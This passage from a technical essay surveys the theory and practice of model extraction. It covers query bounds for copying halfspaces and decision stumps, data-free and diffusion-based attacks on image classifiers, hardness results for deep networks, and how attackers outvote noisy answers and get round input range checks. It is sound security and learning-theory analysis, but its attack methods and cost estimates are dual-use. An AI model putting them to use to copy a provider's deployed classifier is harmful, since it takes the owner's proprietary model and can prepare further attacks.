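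But much of the progress since 2020 has come from making better use of the answers to queries. The neuron wiggle replaced an infeasible computation in an attack that already needed only polynomially many queries. The newest sign test for label-only attacks and the repair for kinks with too few equations both reuse answers the attacker already has.

The attacks also use little of the information in each answer. For the 784-128-1 network, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recovered each of 100,480 parameters to about 29 binary places, or roughly three million bits in total, from three million answers. Each answer was a 64-bit number, but the attack recovered only about one bit per answer, which is no more than a label can carry. Much of each answer is lost because the attacker measures slopes by subtracting nearly equal outputs.

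Using millions of queries to recover the exact weights makes sense mainly for someone preparing another attack. With suitable unlabelled images, Jagielski and colleagues needed only 250 answers to train an accurate copy.

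## Does the saving depend on querying arbitrary points?

The fast algorithms for halfspaces and the attacks that solve for a network's weights both rely on the service labeling any point the attacker constructs. Some attackers will have to choose from a fixed pool instead, for instance because the service rejects inputs that no real customer would send. On some pools, copying a halfspace then takes as many labels as passive learning would, while a decision tree with a single split takes few labels on every pool. With image networks, however, attackers who construct their inputs from scratch have mostly needed far more queries than those with a pool of photographs.

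### Isolated points on a circle

Dasgupta gave the standard example of a pool that defeats active learning. Suppose the pool is 1,000 points evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and the target is a halfspace whose boundary need not pass through the centre. A straight line can separate any one point from the other 999. For a point u, the halfspace ⟨u, x⟩ > 0.99999 contains only u, because ⟨u, x⟩ is 1 at u and about 0.99998 at its nearest neighbours.

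The attacker must distinguish at least 1,001 possible targets. These include one that labels every point negative and, for each point, one that labels only that point positive. Each negative answer rules out a single candidate. After 999 negative answers the last point could still have either label, so in the worst case the attacker must query all 1,000 points. Tolerating k wrong labels in a pool of m points only reduces the number of queries to the order of m/k. If the inputs are spread continuously around the circle, getting the error below ε takes on the order of 1/ε labels, which is no better than passive learning.

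Halfspaces can label this pool in 999,002 ways, and only 2,000 of these separate one point from the rest. Dasgupta showed that if the target is equally likely to be any of the 999,002 labelings, the average number of labels needed grows only as log m. When the two classes are about equal in size, the attacker can query random points until both labels have appeared, then use binary search to find the two places where the label changes. For 1,000 points this takes about 20 labels.

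The number of labels needed depends on the bias of the halfspace, the share p of inputs in the rarer class. Dasgupta, in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, estimates that finding a rare example by random search takes about 1/p labels, and that the binary searches that follow take about log(1/ε). An average over all possible targets is of little use to an attacker who wants to copy a fraud detector, which is designed to flag few inputs. Balance doesn't guarantee a saving on every pool either, because the same construction works for halfspaces that split the inputs evenly if it is given one more dimension and one heavily weighted extra point.

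### One split or two

Decision trees have the same problem at depth two, because two tests can isolate any point in a pool whose points lie along a diagonal. Black, Larsen and colleagues (2025) use such a pool in *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* to show that the attacker may have to query every point.

A tree with one split, called a decision stump, cannot isolate a point in the middle of the diagonal. It compares one feature with one threshold, but the attacker knows neither. The obvious method sorts the pool by each of the d features in turn, runs a binary search on each ordering, and then compares the d thresholds that result. For n points this takes about d·log n labels. Black and colleagues proved that about d + log n are enough on any pool, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. Their algorithm runs the binary searches in parallel, so that each answer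 counts for every feature at once:

1. Choose a feature that could still be the right one. Sort the remaining points by it and query four of them, the two ends and two in between, so that they cut the list into thirds.
2. Sort the four answers by every other feature too. If a positive point comes before a negative one, rule that feature out. Otherwise, its threshold can only lie between the highest negative point and the lowest positive one.
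3. Look for a point that lies below this range for one feature and above it for another. The two features predict different labels for it, so querying it rules one of them out.
4. If no such point exists, up to three further queries either rule out a feature, find the only threshold it could have, or settle the labels of at least a third of the remaining points.

Suppose a lender approves applicants above a cutoff on one feature, either income or age. The answers so far place the cutoff between 30,000 and 40,000 if the feature is income, or between 40 and 50 if it is age. A 60-year-old who earns 20,000 would fail the income test and pass the age test, so that applicant's label shows which feature the lender uses.

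Each round takes at most seven queries and either eliminates a feature, which can happen d times, or removes a third of the points, which can happen about log n times. For 100 features and a million points, the separate binary searches and the final comparison take up to 2,100 queries. The parallel version takes at most about 1,200, a smaller improvement than the formulas suggest.

The same method copies a halfspace with about D + log n labels if the attacker knows that its normal vector is one of D directions. The circle is hard because the halfspace's boundary can face an unlimited number of directions. Restricting them to a cone doesn't help, because even a very narrow one contains enough directions to isolate each point of a suitably placed pool.

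### Random pools and rare classes

Learning from a pool often takes many labels even when the inputs are random, rather than arranged awkwardly like the circle and the diagonal. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2025) assumes that every feature independently follows a standard bell curve. It proves that, with a pool of m such inputs, some halfspace of bias p requires about d/(p·log m) labels, leaving out further logarithmic factors, before the error falls below p/2. With query synthesis, about min(1/p, 1/ε) + d·polylog(1/ε) labels are enough, where polylog means some fixed power of the logarithm.

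Take d = 100 and p = ε = 0.01, and ignore the logarithms. The pool-based learner needs 100/0.01 = 10,000 labels, the same as a passive learner, while query synthesis needs 100 + 100 = 200. (A copy that always gives the commoner label is already wrong on only 1% of inputs, so ε = 0.01 is too easy a goal. The lower bound applies from ε = 0.005 down, where these two figures are still 10,000 and 200.)

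The lower bound is high because finding one rare example barely helps the attacker find the next. In high dimensions, random inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, and a rare example points only slightly more towards the target's normal vector w than other inputs do. In 10,000 dimensions, with p = 0.01, the cosine of the angle between a rare example and w is about 0.027. If the attacker has one rare example and next queries the most similar input in a pool of a million, the chance that this input is also rare rises only from 1% to about 1.4%. Each further rare example therefore takes almost another 1/p queries. The attacker must average about d rare examples to get a vector that points clearly towards w, and finding that many takes about d/p queries.

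The proof makes this precise by counting. In a sequence of r queries, the k rare examples can occupy (r choose k) sets of positions. When the inputs are nearly perpendicular, a randomly chosen target puts all of any given k inputs in the rare class with probability only about p^k. The product of these two numbers is tiny unless r is around k/p.

A cleverer learner cannot avoid the search for rare examples. If a copy's error is at most p/2, at least half of the inputs it assigns to the rare class belong there. The attacker could then use the copy to collect d rare examples with only about d more queries, so learning the target cannot take many fewer queries than finding d rare examples without a copy.

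For d = 100, though, the figure of 10,000 is too high. The cosine is about 0.26, and the most similar input in a pool of a million is rare with a probability of about 13%. The proof only shows that the attacker must find about d/(t⁴·ln m) rare examples, where t is the distance of the boundary from the origin. That is less than one for t = 2.33 (p = 0.01). The theorem describes what happens as d grows and gives little useful information about a classifier with 100 features.

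An attacker who can synthesize inputs has to search for rare examples only once. In the algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues, the attacker first uses random queries to estimate p and find some rare examples. The attacker then constructs inputs close to the estimated boundary, where both labels are common and each answer is informative. Each round takes about d queries and reduces the error in the boundary's direction by a constant factor. An exponentially large pool would contain inputs close to those the attacker constructs, which is why the lower bound for pools weakens as m grows.

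An attacker who already has a few rare examples, such as spam from their own inbox, can skip the 1/p term altogether.

### Reaching the rare class from a distance

Even without such examples, an attacker who gets noise-free answers can avoid the 1/p term by querying points very far from any real input. This is possible because a halfspace with an intercept is also a halfspace through the origin in one more dimension. If the target is f(x) = sign(⟨w, x⟩ + b), and we define W = (w, b) and X = (x, 1), then ⟨W, X⟩ = ⟨w, x⟩ + b, so f(x) = sign⟨W, X⟩.

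An algorithm for halfspaces through the origin may ask for the label of any vector (z, s) in d + 1 dimensions, but real inputs always have 1 as their last coordinate. Rescaling gets round this, since ⟨W, (z, s)⟩ = s·(⟨w, z/s⟩ + b):

- If s is positive, the attacker queries the input z/s and uses its label.
- If s is negative, the attacker queries z/s and reverses the label.
- If s is zero, no input corresponds exactly, but Rz gives the right label for any R large enough that R·|⟨w, z⟩| exceeds |b|.

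The closer s is to zero, the farther away the query lies. The attacker can now run, for example, dimension coupling in d + 1 dimensions, and p does not appear in its query count.

This reduces the number of queries needed for Dasgupta's circle from 1,000 to about 25. At a distance of 1,000 from the centre, the halfspace that isolates u gives a positive label in every direction within 89.9 degrees of u, which is almost half of them, so two queries on opposite sides nearly always return different labels. Binary search around this larger circle then finds the edges of the positive region, and u lies in the direction of its middle.

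Dasgupta's second paper contains a version for pools. It places the circle at height 1 in three dimensions and considers halfspaces through the origin. If the pool also contains points from a similar circle at height 0, every halfspace with a slanted boundary cuts that second circle in half, so the attacker can use binary search there to find where to look on the first. About log(1/ε) labels are then enough. But if such points make up a share τ of the inputs, the attacker has to collect about 1/τ unlabelled inputs to find one.

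A service can block distant queries by checking that each input lies in a plausible range. A lender's form might reject an income of a trillion, and an image service accepts only pixel values within fixed limits. The range has to be narrow for the check to have much effect. In the example with d = 100 and p = 0.01, a typical input has length about 10. Suppose the attacker sends two inputs of equal length in opposite directions, hoping to get one label of each kind.

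| Greatest length the service accepts | Chance that the pair gets different labels |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98% |
| 100 | 82% |
| 20 | 24% |
| 10 | 2% |

At a limit of 10, the pair does no better than two random inputs. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite an earlier proof that if inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere and the attacker can query only points on it, finding the first rare example takes on the order of 1/p queries, even when every answer is true. The bound is almost the same for a solid ball.

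So a strict range check restores the 1/p term, but the attacker needs those extra queries only once. Binary search between a rare example and a common one finds a point x₀ on the boundary, where ⟨w, x₀⟩ + b = 0. Then f(x₀ + v) = sign⟨w, v⟩, which is again a halfspace through the origin, so the attacker can copy it using only queries near x₀. With p = 0.01, the check adds about 100 queries, or one cent at the earlier price of $0.0001 per query. If the rare class were one input in 100,000, it would add about $10.

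Distant queries are also vulnerable to noise. Real inputs almost never fall so far out, so noise could make the answer to every distant query wrong while changing hardly any answers to real inputs.

Unlike a pool, constructed points also don't show where the real inputs lie. Freund, Seung and colleagues cite a proof by Eisenberg and Rivest that constructed queries cannot reduce the number of examples a learner needs when the input distribution is unknown. The service doesn't charge the attacker for unlabelled inputs, so the best-equipped attacker has a pool and can also construct queries.

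### Labels for unnatural inputs

Baum and Lang reported in 1992 that people could not label constructed inputs. For example, an image halfway between a 3 and an 8 may not look like any digit. Dasgupta calls such queries "bewildering for a human to classify" and cites Baum and Lang's work when he explains why he studies pools of unlabeled examples.

A deployed model computes a score for each class from any list of numbers of the right length, and the service returns the class with the highest score unless the provider has added a check or a "none of these" option.

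Getting an answer is not the same as learning something useful from it. The same d weights determine a halfspace's label everywhere, so a strange input can reveal as much about them as a realistic one. An image network has far more freedom, and its label for a meaningless picture may say little about how it treats photographs. (The attacks that solve for a network's weights can still use meaningless inputs, because they look for kinks and not for typical behaviour.)

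### Generated images against natural ones

Data-free attacks on image networks show how unnatural inputs increase the number of queries needed. Most of these attacks, like DFME, train a second network, the generator, to construct their queries. *Attackers Can Do Better* collected published results on CIFAR-10. The table pairs attacks whose copies were about equally accurate. The natural images come from collections unrelated to the target's task.

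| Answers | Inputs | Queries | Accuracy of copy | Accuracy of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Natural | 30,000 | 83.1% | 92.2% |
| Labels | Generated | 8 million | 84.5% | 95.5% |
| Probabilities | Natural | 100,000 | 88.2% | 94.6% |
| Probabilities | Generated | 20 million | 88.1% | 95.5% |

The generated inputs required 200 to 270 times as many queries, but individual results vary widely. With labels only, one attack that used generated images reached 87.9% accuracy with 8 million queries and another reached only 29.6% with 6 million, while one that used natural images reached only 53.6% with 100,000. Oliynyk found the same overall pattern across 47 papers. Most experiments used fewer than 50,000 queries, but data-free attacks with millions of queries used at least 100 for every image in the target's training set. Part of the gap arises because an attacker with real images has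 to stop when the images run out.

*Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) attributes the earlier attacks' use of about 20 million queries to the way they train the generator. To increase disagreement between the copy and the target, the attacker needs to know how the target's output would change if the image changed slightly. The target's gradients are hidden, so the attacker estimates them by querying slightly shifted copies of each image and comparing the answers. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so it can be shifted in many directions. When the target returns only labels, a small shift usually leaves the label unchanged, so the comparison is uninformative.

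Better training has reduced the number of queries somewhat. The attack in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) reached 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after about 2 million queries. Some attacks save queries by reusing generated images that lie near the decision boundary, according to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*.

A generator that someone else has already trained makes a much bigger difference. *Attackers Can Do Better* reached 78.6% fidelity with 10,000 labels using artificial images from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) set a budget of 5,000 queries for CIFAR-10 and sent them all in a single pass, so the attacker constructs the inputs but does not adapt them to the answers.

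The newest of these attacks, *DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026), does adapt its queries to the target. It searches the images that Stable Diffusion can produce for ones that make the target uncertain, then queries a cluster of variations on each. Thesia and Suthar compared it with Knockoff Nets, which queries natural images, and gave both attacks only the target's labels. The table gives fidelity for Knockoff Nets first, then DiMEx.

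| Target's data | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 45.2%, 52.1% | 68.4%, 81.5% | 91.2%, 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.4%, 41.5% | 55.2%, 68.9% | 79.2%, 83.1% |
| GTSRB | 42.1%, 55.4% | 75.4%, 86.3% | 96.8%, 96.1% |
| STL-10 | 41.5%, 45.2% | 62.1%, 71.4% | 81.2%, 80.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.0%, 20.0% | 35.0%, 45.0% | 55.0%, 59.4% |

DiMEx was ahead on all five data sets at the two smaller budgets and on three of them at the largest. If these results hold up, constructed inputs no longer need more queries than natural ones.

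Two results in this comparison give reason for caution. DFME, an older data-free attack, reaches 85.2% fidelity on CIFAR-10 after 100,000 label-only queries, although other papers report that such attacks need millions. The natural-image baseline also looks weak at 55.2%. Pal and colleagues reached 63.8% with 10,000 random ImageNet pictures, though on a different CIFAR-10 target.

It is also unclear how much the search contributes. Thesia and Suthar measure uncertainty by the entropy of the target's output, but when a service returns only a label, that entropy is always zero and cannot guide the search. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, 10,000 randomly chosen Stable Diffusion images gave 70.6% fidelity to a pre-trained ResNet-34, the same kind of target that DiMEx copied with 68.9% fidelity. The copy in that experiment was also pre-trained, so the comparison is not exact, but most of the benefit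 plausibly comes from the generator.

Stable Diffusion learned from natural images, and Oliynyk points out that attacks with such generators use natural data implicitly. In effect, the generator is a very large pool. The evidence therefore fits a simpler explanation, that image networks take fewer queries to copy when the inputs resemble the ones they were built for, whether those inputs come from a pool or are synthesized.

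Natural images can fail this test too. *MAZE* (2020) reports that Knockoff Nets can produce a copy with up to 97% of the target's accuracy when the attacker's images suit the task, but only 41% when the attacker queries a clothing classifier with handwritten digits. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020) likewise argues that a substitute pool must be close to the target's training data. Data-free attacks would be most useful against specialised targets, such as classifiers of medical scans, for which no suitable public pool exists. DiMEx was tested on house numbers, traffic signs and everyday objects, all of which a general image generator can produce.

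## Why deep networks have no comparable query bound

Nobody has proved that close to d·log(1/ε) labels are enough to copy a deep network, whether the attacker draws queries from a pool or constructs them. For some networks no such proof is possible. A network can behave differently in a region too small to find by searching, or compute a function that no known algorithm can learn in a reasonable time, however many answers it gets. The existing bounds for deep networks assume a good deal about the target, and most grow much faster than the bound for halfspaces.

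### Why halving the version space is not enough

The halfspace proofs measure how much each answer shrinks the version space. This works because all the halfspaces left in a small version space agree on nearly every input, at least when the inputs are well spread. A large network, however, can change its label for one input and keep all its other labels.

Suppose the attacker has a pool of 1,000 images. Along almost any direction in the input space, the images project to 1,000 different values. Three hidden units can produce a spike at one of these values and zero at the others, so a network with a single hidden layer of 3,000 units can give the pool any of the 2^1000 possible labellings. Each answer halves the number of labellings that remain, which is as fast as binary search, but the attacker still needs 1,000 answers because each one reveals only the label of the image queried. Even after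 999 answers, the last image could have either label. Halfspaces, by comparison, can label the 1,000 points on Dasgupta's circle in only about a million ways, or 2^20.

The disagreement coefficient does not give a useful bound either. For every image in the pool, some network differs from the target on that image alone, as with the decision trees that isolate single points on a diagonal. The coefficient is therefore 1,000, the highest value possible for a pool of 1,000 images.

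Chandrasekaran and colleagues, who argue for treating extraction as active learning, acknowledge this gap. They write that the effect of a query on the set of remaining candidates is very complicated to analyse for deep networks, and they leave it to future work. Seven years later, Wang and Dughmi describe the theory of query synthesis as much less developed than that of pool-based learning, especially for infinite and nonlinear classes.

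### A network that is zero outside one box

Jagielski and colleagues proved a stricter limit for attackers who want an exact copy, using a small network whose output is zero everywhere except inside one tiny box.

The network is built from tents. For a feature x and an interval from a to b with midpoint c, let

T(x) = 2/(b − a) · [ReLU(x − a) − 2·ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − b)].

This is zero outside the interval and rises to 1 at the midpoint. The network adds up one tent for each of k features and passes the total through another ReLU:

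f(x) = ReLU(T₁(x₁) + … + T_k(x_k) − (k − 1)).

No tent exceeds 1, so the total can exceed k − 1 only if every tent is above zero, which means x lies inside the box on all k features. (The paper's formula omits the factor of 2, and without it the output would be zero everywhere for k ≥ 2.) For example, if the box runs from 0.3 to 0.4 on the first of two features and from 0.7 to 0.8 on the second, the output at its centre, (0.35, 0.75), is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. At (0.35, 0.5) it is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

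Dividing each feature's range into p intervals gives p^k boxes. If the attacker knows everything about the target except which box it uses, a query in a wrong box returns zero and rules out only that box. Choosing queries adaptively doesn't help, because every answer is zero until a query lands in the right box. The attacker needs p^k − 1 queries in the worst case and about half as many on average. The theorem of Jagielski and colleagues therefore gives a class of two-layer networks of width 3k that take on the order of p^k queries to extract, even if each answer includes the logits.

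Ten features with 256 possible values each, as in an 8-bit image, give 2^80 boxes, or about 10^24. The network has only 30 units in its first layer, but a billion queries would have less than a 1 in 10^15 chance of finding the box.

The construction needs the outer ReLU, which makes the output flat outside the box and so leaves no kinks there to find. Without it, the output would be a sum of tents, with a kink wherever x₁ = a₁, whatever the values of the other features. An attacker could then find all the tents with one line search per feature, so this construction doesn't rule out the provable learners for networks with one hidden layer.

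Hegedűs introduced a general measure of this difficulty in 1995, the extended teaching dimension, which Wang and Dughmi describe as the standard one for finite classes. For every labelling of all the inputs, there is a smallest number of labels that must be revealed before at most one candidate fits them. The extended teaching dimension is the largest of these numbers, and no learner can guarantee to identify every target with fewer queries. For thresholds on a grid it is at most 2. For the boxes it is p^k − 1, because each label revealed from an all-zero labelling rules out only one box.

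### Accurate on average but wrong somewhere

An attacker can still make a useful copy despite the hidden box. If inputs are uniformly random, a copy that always returns zero agrees with the target on all but a p^(−k) share of them, and the attacker can make it without any queries. Jagielski and colleagues note that real inputs tend to occupy a small part of the input space, which makes high fidelity on them much easier than functional equivalence.

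The size of the difference is clear from a result by Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, who name model extraction as one of its applications. Their learner may choose queries adaptively and receives the network's exact numerical output. To guarantee an error below 1/1024 on every input, for every network with L layers of width at most 3d and weights no larger than c, it needs at least

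2^d · c^(dL) · (3d)^(d(L−2))

queries. For 15 features, seven layers and weights of at most 2, that is about 10^160, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. If the learner only has to keep the average squared error small, the number of samples is polynomial.

The proof again relies on boxes that no query has reached. Cutting each of 15 features into thirds gives 14.3 million boxes, so a million queries leave at least 93% of them empty. A network with a spike in an empty box gives the same answers to those queries as one without the spike. Deeper networks can build taller and narrower spikes, which is why the bound grows with depth.

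Berner and colleagues also trained networks to imitate small networks with random weights, using randomly placed samples. In one case with 100 samples, the copy's average error was 0.00024 but its largest was 0.0027, because the target had spikes between the samples. The proof leaves open whether most networks behave like this or only a few do.

Later work calls this kind of mismatch the theory-to-practice gap. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (2025) explains that a small network may represent a function very well even though no method can find that network from a correspondingly small number of samples.

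### Networks that compute pseudorandom functions

Some networks compute pseudorandom functions from cryptography, and no efficient attacker can make even a rough copy of them. A pseudorandom function has a secret key, and without the key no efficient algorithm can tell its outputs from coin flips, even if it chooses the inputs. If an attacker could use queries to build a copy that was right on 60% of new inputs, they could test whether a function was pseudorandom or truly random by checking the copy's predictions on inputs they had not queried. For coin flips the copy would be right only half the time, so an efficient attack would break the pseudorandom function.

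This argument goes back to Valiant in 1984. In 1995, Angluin and Kharitonov proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that Boolean circuits remain hard to learn even when the learner chooses the queries. Those results concern inputs made of zeros and ones. A ReLU network accepts any real numbers, so an attacker might learn more by querying points between the binary inputs, where the network's kinks could reveal its weights.

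Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, closed this route, building on a method by Daniely and Vardi. Their network first converts each real number to 0 or 1 according to its sign. A ReLU network is continuous, so it cannot jump from 0 to 1, and numbers very close to zero come out somewhere in between. The network therefore also computes a penalty that is large whenever any number is in this range, subtracts it from the output and applies a final ReLU:

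output = ReLU(pseudorandom function of the signs − penalty).

The penalty pushes the output to zero near the troublesome points, and the signs are exact everywhere else. An attacker who could query only the original zero-one function could therefore work out every answer the network gives, so the attacker learns nothing extra from real-valued queries.

No efficient learner can bring the mean squared error on Gaussian inputs down to 1/16 for every such network, even if it can query any point in the input space. This holds for networks with six hidden layers if the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption is true, and for some fixed number of layers if the Learning with Errors assumption is true. Both assumptions underlie encryption schemes. An efficient query algorithm does exist for networks with one hidden layer. Chen and colleagues note that fully closing the gap between that algorithm and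 the hardness results seems tied to an old open question about how shallow a circuit for a pseudorandom function can be.

### Too many queries or too much computation

The cryptographic barrier makes copying take too much computing time, whereas the hidden box makes it take too many queries, so a faster computer would help only against the first. Suppose a pseudorandom function has a 128-bit key and the attacker obtains 256 labels. A wrong key gives the right label about half the time, so it fits all 256 with a probability of about 2^(−256). There are only 2^128 keys, so almost certainly only the true one fits. The labels therefore contain enough information for a perfect copy, even if the queries were not well chosen, but finding the key by trial could take 2^128 attempts.

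Other limits apply only to certain ways of learning. A statistical-query algorithm sees only approximate averages over the data, never individual examples. Its "queries" are requests for these averages, not inputs sent to a service. Training by gradient descent works in a broadly similar way. Chen and colleagues proved, without any cryptographic assumption, that statistical-query algorithms cannot efficiently learn all networks with two hidden layers. Jagielski and colleagues cite a related result by Das and others that learning deep networks with random weights requires a number of samples exponential in their depth.

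An attacker can sometimes escape such a limit by changing method. One of the proofs by Chen and colleagues uses parities, which depend on whether the number of 1s among a secret set of features is odd. Averages reveal almost nothing about the set, but an attacker who can choose inputs can identify it by turning on one feature at a time, which takes d queries for d features. An attacker who has only random examples can still identify the set with ordinary linear algebra.

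### What the positive results assume

*Active Learning with Neural Networks* (Zhu and Nowak, 2022) gives the best-developed guarantees for active learning with deep networks. Zhu and Nowak found two earlier attempts. One covered only noise-free, one-dimensional data, and the other treated the network as a linear function and gave bounds that could be vacuous.

In their setting, the same input may receive different labels, and η(x) is the probability that x is labeled positive. They assume that η changes smoothly and that few inputs have η close to ½, where the label is nearly random. More precisely, the share of inputs with η within τ of ½ is at most a constant times τ^β. Their learner keeps every network that fits the labels reasonably well and requests an input's label only when these networks disagree about it.

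Under the weakest smoothness condition analyzed, with β = 1, active learning needs about θ·(1/ε)^((d+2)/2) labels to get within ε of the lowest possible error, where θ is the disagreement coefficient of the networks. Passive learning needs about (1/ε)^((d+3)/2). For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, leaving out constants and θ, active learning needs a million labels and passive learning needs 3.2 million. For CIFAR-10 images, where d = 3,072, the active learning bound at the same ε is about 10^1537 labels.

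Even this modest saving is uncertain, because θ can be as large as (1/ε)^(1/2), which would cancel it. Zhu and Nowak identified special cases where θ is small, such as when only countably many inputs can occur, but left a general analysis to future work.

Zhu and Nowak also proved a much smaller bound for functions whose total amount of bending is limited, a class that includes suitably scaled networks with one hidden layer. For β = 1 in high dimensions, this bound is roughly θ/ε², so ε = 0.01 requires about 10,000θ labels, up to a constant factor. The bound still grows as a power of 1/ε rather than logarithmically.

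Zhu and Nowak did obtain a bound that grows only as a power of log(1/ε), by allowing the copy to abstain. Each abstention counts as slightly less error than a random guess, 0.5 − γ instead of 0.5, where γ might be 0.01. But the number of labels can also grow as 1/γ to a power that increases with d. They proved that some such growth is unavoidable even when η is a single ReLU unit plus a constant. A single unit can be zero everywhere except in a small region at the edge of the input space, and in high dimensions that region could be in exponentially many places.

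The smoothness assumption also fits extraction poorly. If a target always gives the same input the same label, η jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary. The theorems could cover such a target only if its two classes were far apart, with no inputs between them.

Newer results are stronger but cover much simpler networks, with no more than one hidden layer. *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (2026) gives a query algorithm for a single ReLU unit with Gaussian inputs, which works even if no such unit fits the answers exactly. When the attacker knows the unit's threshold and the length of its weight vector, the first stage takes about 1/p + d·log(1/ε) queries, where p reflects how often the unit is on. This resembles the bound for halfspaces with a rare class. *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (2026) settles whether a learner can handle sums of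 ReLU units with positive weights in polynomial time, which Chen and colleagues had listed as an open question.

### How much information the weights contain

A counting argument gives a rough idea of what an exact copy would cost even if an attacker could choose perfect queries. The CIFAR-10 network used to test the sign-recovery attacks has about 1.2 million weights. At 32 bits each, they contain 38.4 million bits. A label from ten classes carries at most log2(10) ≈ 3.32 bits, so if the weights are incompressible, the attacker needs at least

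38,400,000 / 3.32 ≈ 11.6 million labels.

At $0.0001 per query, these would cost about $1,160.

Here, "incompressible" means that every setting of the weights is equally likely and gives a different classifier. This is not quite true, because reordering the units in a layer or rescaling a unit leaves the classifier unchanged. In this network, with eight hidden layers of 256 units, such changes account for only about 0.2% of the bits. The precision of the weights matters far more. If 8 bits per weight were enough to determine every label, the minimum would fall to 2.9 million.

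Real attacks on deep networks need far more labels than this minimum. A digit classifier with six hidden layers of 16 units has about 14,000 weights, so the count gives a minimum of about 136,000 labels. The label-only attack described earlier would need more than 200 million, roughly 1,500 times as many. For halfspaces, dimension coupling needed at most 1.8 times the minimum.

The same count makes the standard guarantee for passive learning useless. A network with 38.4 million bits of weights is one of 2^38,400,000 candidates. The bound used earlier for small decision trees, ln(number of candidates)/ε, guarantees an error of 1% only after about 2.7 billion random examples. Yet networks learn to classify CIFAR-10 well from its 50,000 training images.

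### Why a useful copy needs far fewer answers

Most of the bits in the target's weights have little effect on how it labels photographs. The weights also determine its answers to noise and other inputs that no customer would send, and a copy can get all of those wrong and still be useful.

Suppose the attacker has 50,000 unlabelled images that fall into 200 clusters, and the target gives 98% of the images in each cluster the same label. The attacker queries the target on three images per cluster and assigns the majority label to the whole cluster. With two classes, the copy would disagree with the target on about 2.1% of the images after 600 queries. This calculation does not depend on the number of weights in the target. Jagielski and colleagues trained real copies with 250 answers, and those copies relied on unlabelled images in a similar way.

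Pre-training helps for a related reason. A copy that starts from weights trained on a public image collection already contains millions of bits of information about images in general, which the attacker did not have to get by querying the target.

### What a theorem about trained networks would have to assume

Jagielski and colleagues note that any claim to recover a functionally equivalent network efficiently must rest on an assumption that rules out the bad cases. The usual assumption is that every hidden unit switches often enough for an attacker to find it, which looks unsafe because Ito and colleagues found persistent units. Measuring error only on likely inputs would be more realistic.

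A theorem would also have to exclude networks that compute pseudorandom functions, and a natural way to do this is to assume that the target was produced by training. Suppose a provider's training procedure reliably reaches 97% accuracy from n labelled examples. An attacker who ran the same procedure on n fresh examples with true labels would get a copy that is also 97% accurate, and the copy and the target would agree on at least 94% of inputs. No efficient training procedure could reach that accuracy on a pseudorandom function, so someone would have to put the key into the weights by other means. In practice the attacker would buy labels from the target, so the theorem would also have to assume that the procedure tolerates the target's mistakes.

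This argument bounds the number of queries needed for a fairly faithful copy by the number of examples the target itself needed. To show that active learning does better, a theorem would have to limit how the plausible copies can differ from one another. If every network that fits the answers counts as plausible, the copies can disagree on almost any unqueried input. Counting only networks that keep the same label throughout each cluster of similar inputs would reduce the number of unknown labels from 50,000 to 200 in the example with 200 clusters. But this reduction would come from the unlabelled data, and the attacker could choose all the queries in advance.

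Adaptive queries would give the attacker a saving like that of binary search only if each answer also determined labels in clusters the attacker had not queried. Halfspaces allow this because a few numbers determine the whole boundary. For decision trees, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues had to restrict both the shape of the tree and the arrangement of the pool to control the disagreement coefficient. A comparable result for deep networks would require a small disagreement coefficient among the networks training is likely to produce, on the inputs likely to occur.

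An attacker could not confirm most of these assumptions by querying the target. For example, if a provider added a hidden box to a trained network, the answers to almost any feasible list of queries would stay the same.

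## Does noise in the answers remove the saving?

The fast algorithms for halfspaces need correct answers, because binary search discards half the candidates after each answer and never reconsiders them. A service can exploit this by returning some false labels. If the errors are equally likely for every query, the attacker needs more queries, but the number still grows only with log(1/ε). If the errors cluster near the target's boundary, where an active learner sends most of its queries, the attacker loses this logarithmic growth but can still copy the target by learning passively.

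### Outvoting random errors

Suppose the service answers each query falsely with probability at most ρ, where ρ is below ½, and makes a fresh random choice every time. Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved that any query-synthesis learner still works against such a service. The attacker sends each of the learner's queries r times and passes on the most frequent answer. If the learner needs q true answers to succeed with probability 1 − δ, the attacker sets

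r = 8·ln(q/δ)/(1 − 2ρ)²

and succeeds with probability at least 1 − 2δ after qr queries.

The proof uses the fact that, on average, at most ρr of the r answers are false. A vote is wrong only if the number of false answers exceeds ρr by at least (½ − ρ)r. By a Chernoff bound, which limits how far such a count strays from its average, this happens with probability at most e^(−r(1−2ρ)²/8), which equals δ/q for the chosen r. The chance that any of the q votes is wrong is therefore at most δ. If every vote is right, the learner has seen only true answers and fails with probability at most δ, so the total probability of failure is at most 2δ.

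The halfspace trained on handwritten digits took 900 queries to copy without noise. With ρ = 0.4 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 2,280 repeats of each query, or about two million in total. At $0.0001 each, they would cost $205. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper bound of the same kind, allows the formula's constant to be 2 instead of 8, which reduces the total to about 513,000 queries.

Voting wastes queries because the attacker becomes almost certain of each answer before asking the next question. A noise-tolerant version of dimension coupling instead keeps a probability for every direction on the circle. Each query splits the total probability in half. With ρ = 0.4, the attacker multiplies the half that agrees with the answer by 1.2 and the other half by 0.8. The attacker never rules a direction out completely, so later answers can correct a false one. In the experiments of Chandrasekaran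 and colleagues, this method copied the digits halfspace at ρ = 0.4 with 36,546 queries, which cost $3.65. The attacker must know ρ in advance to use it.

A better algorithm could not save much more. An answer that is false with probability 0.4 gives at most 0.029 bits of information, so the earlier minimum of 842 correct labels rises to about 29,000 noisy ones.

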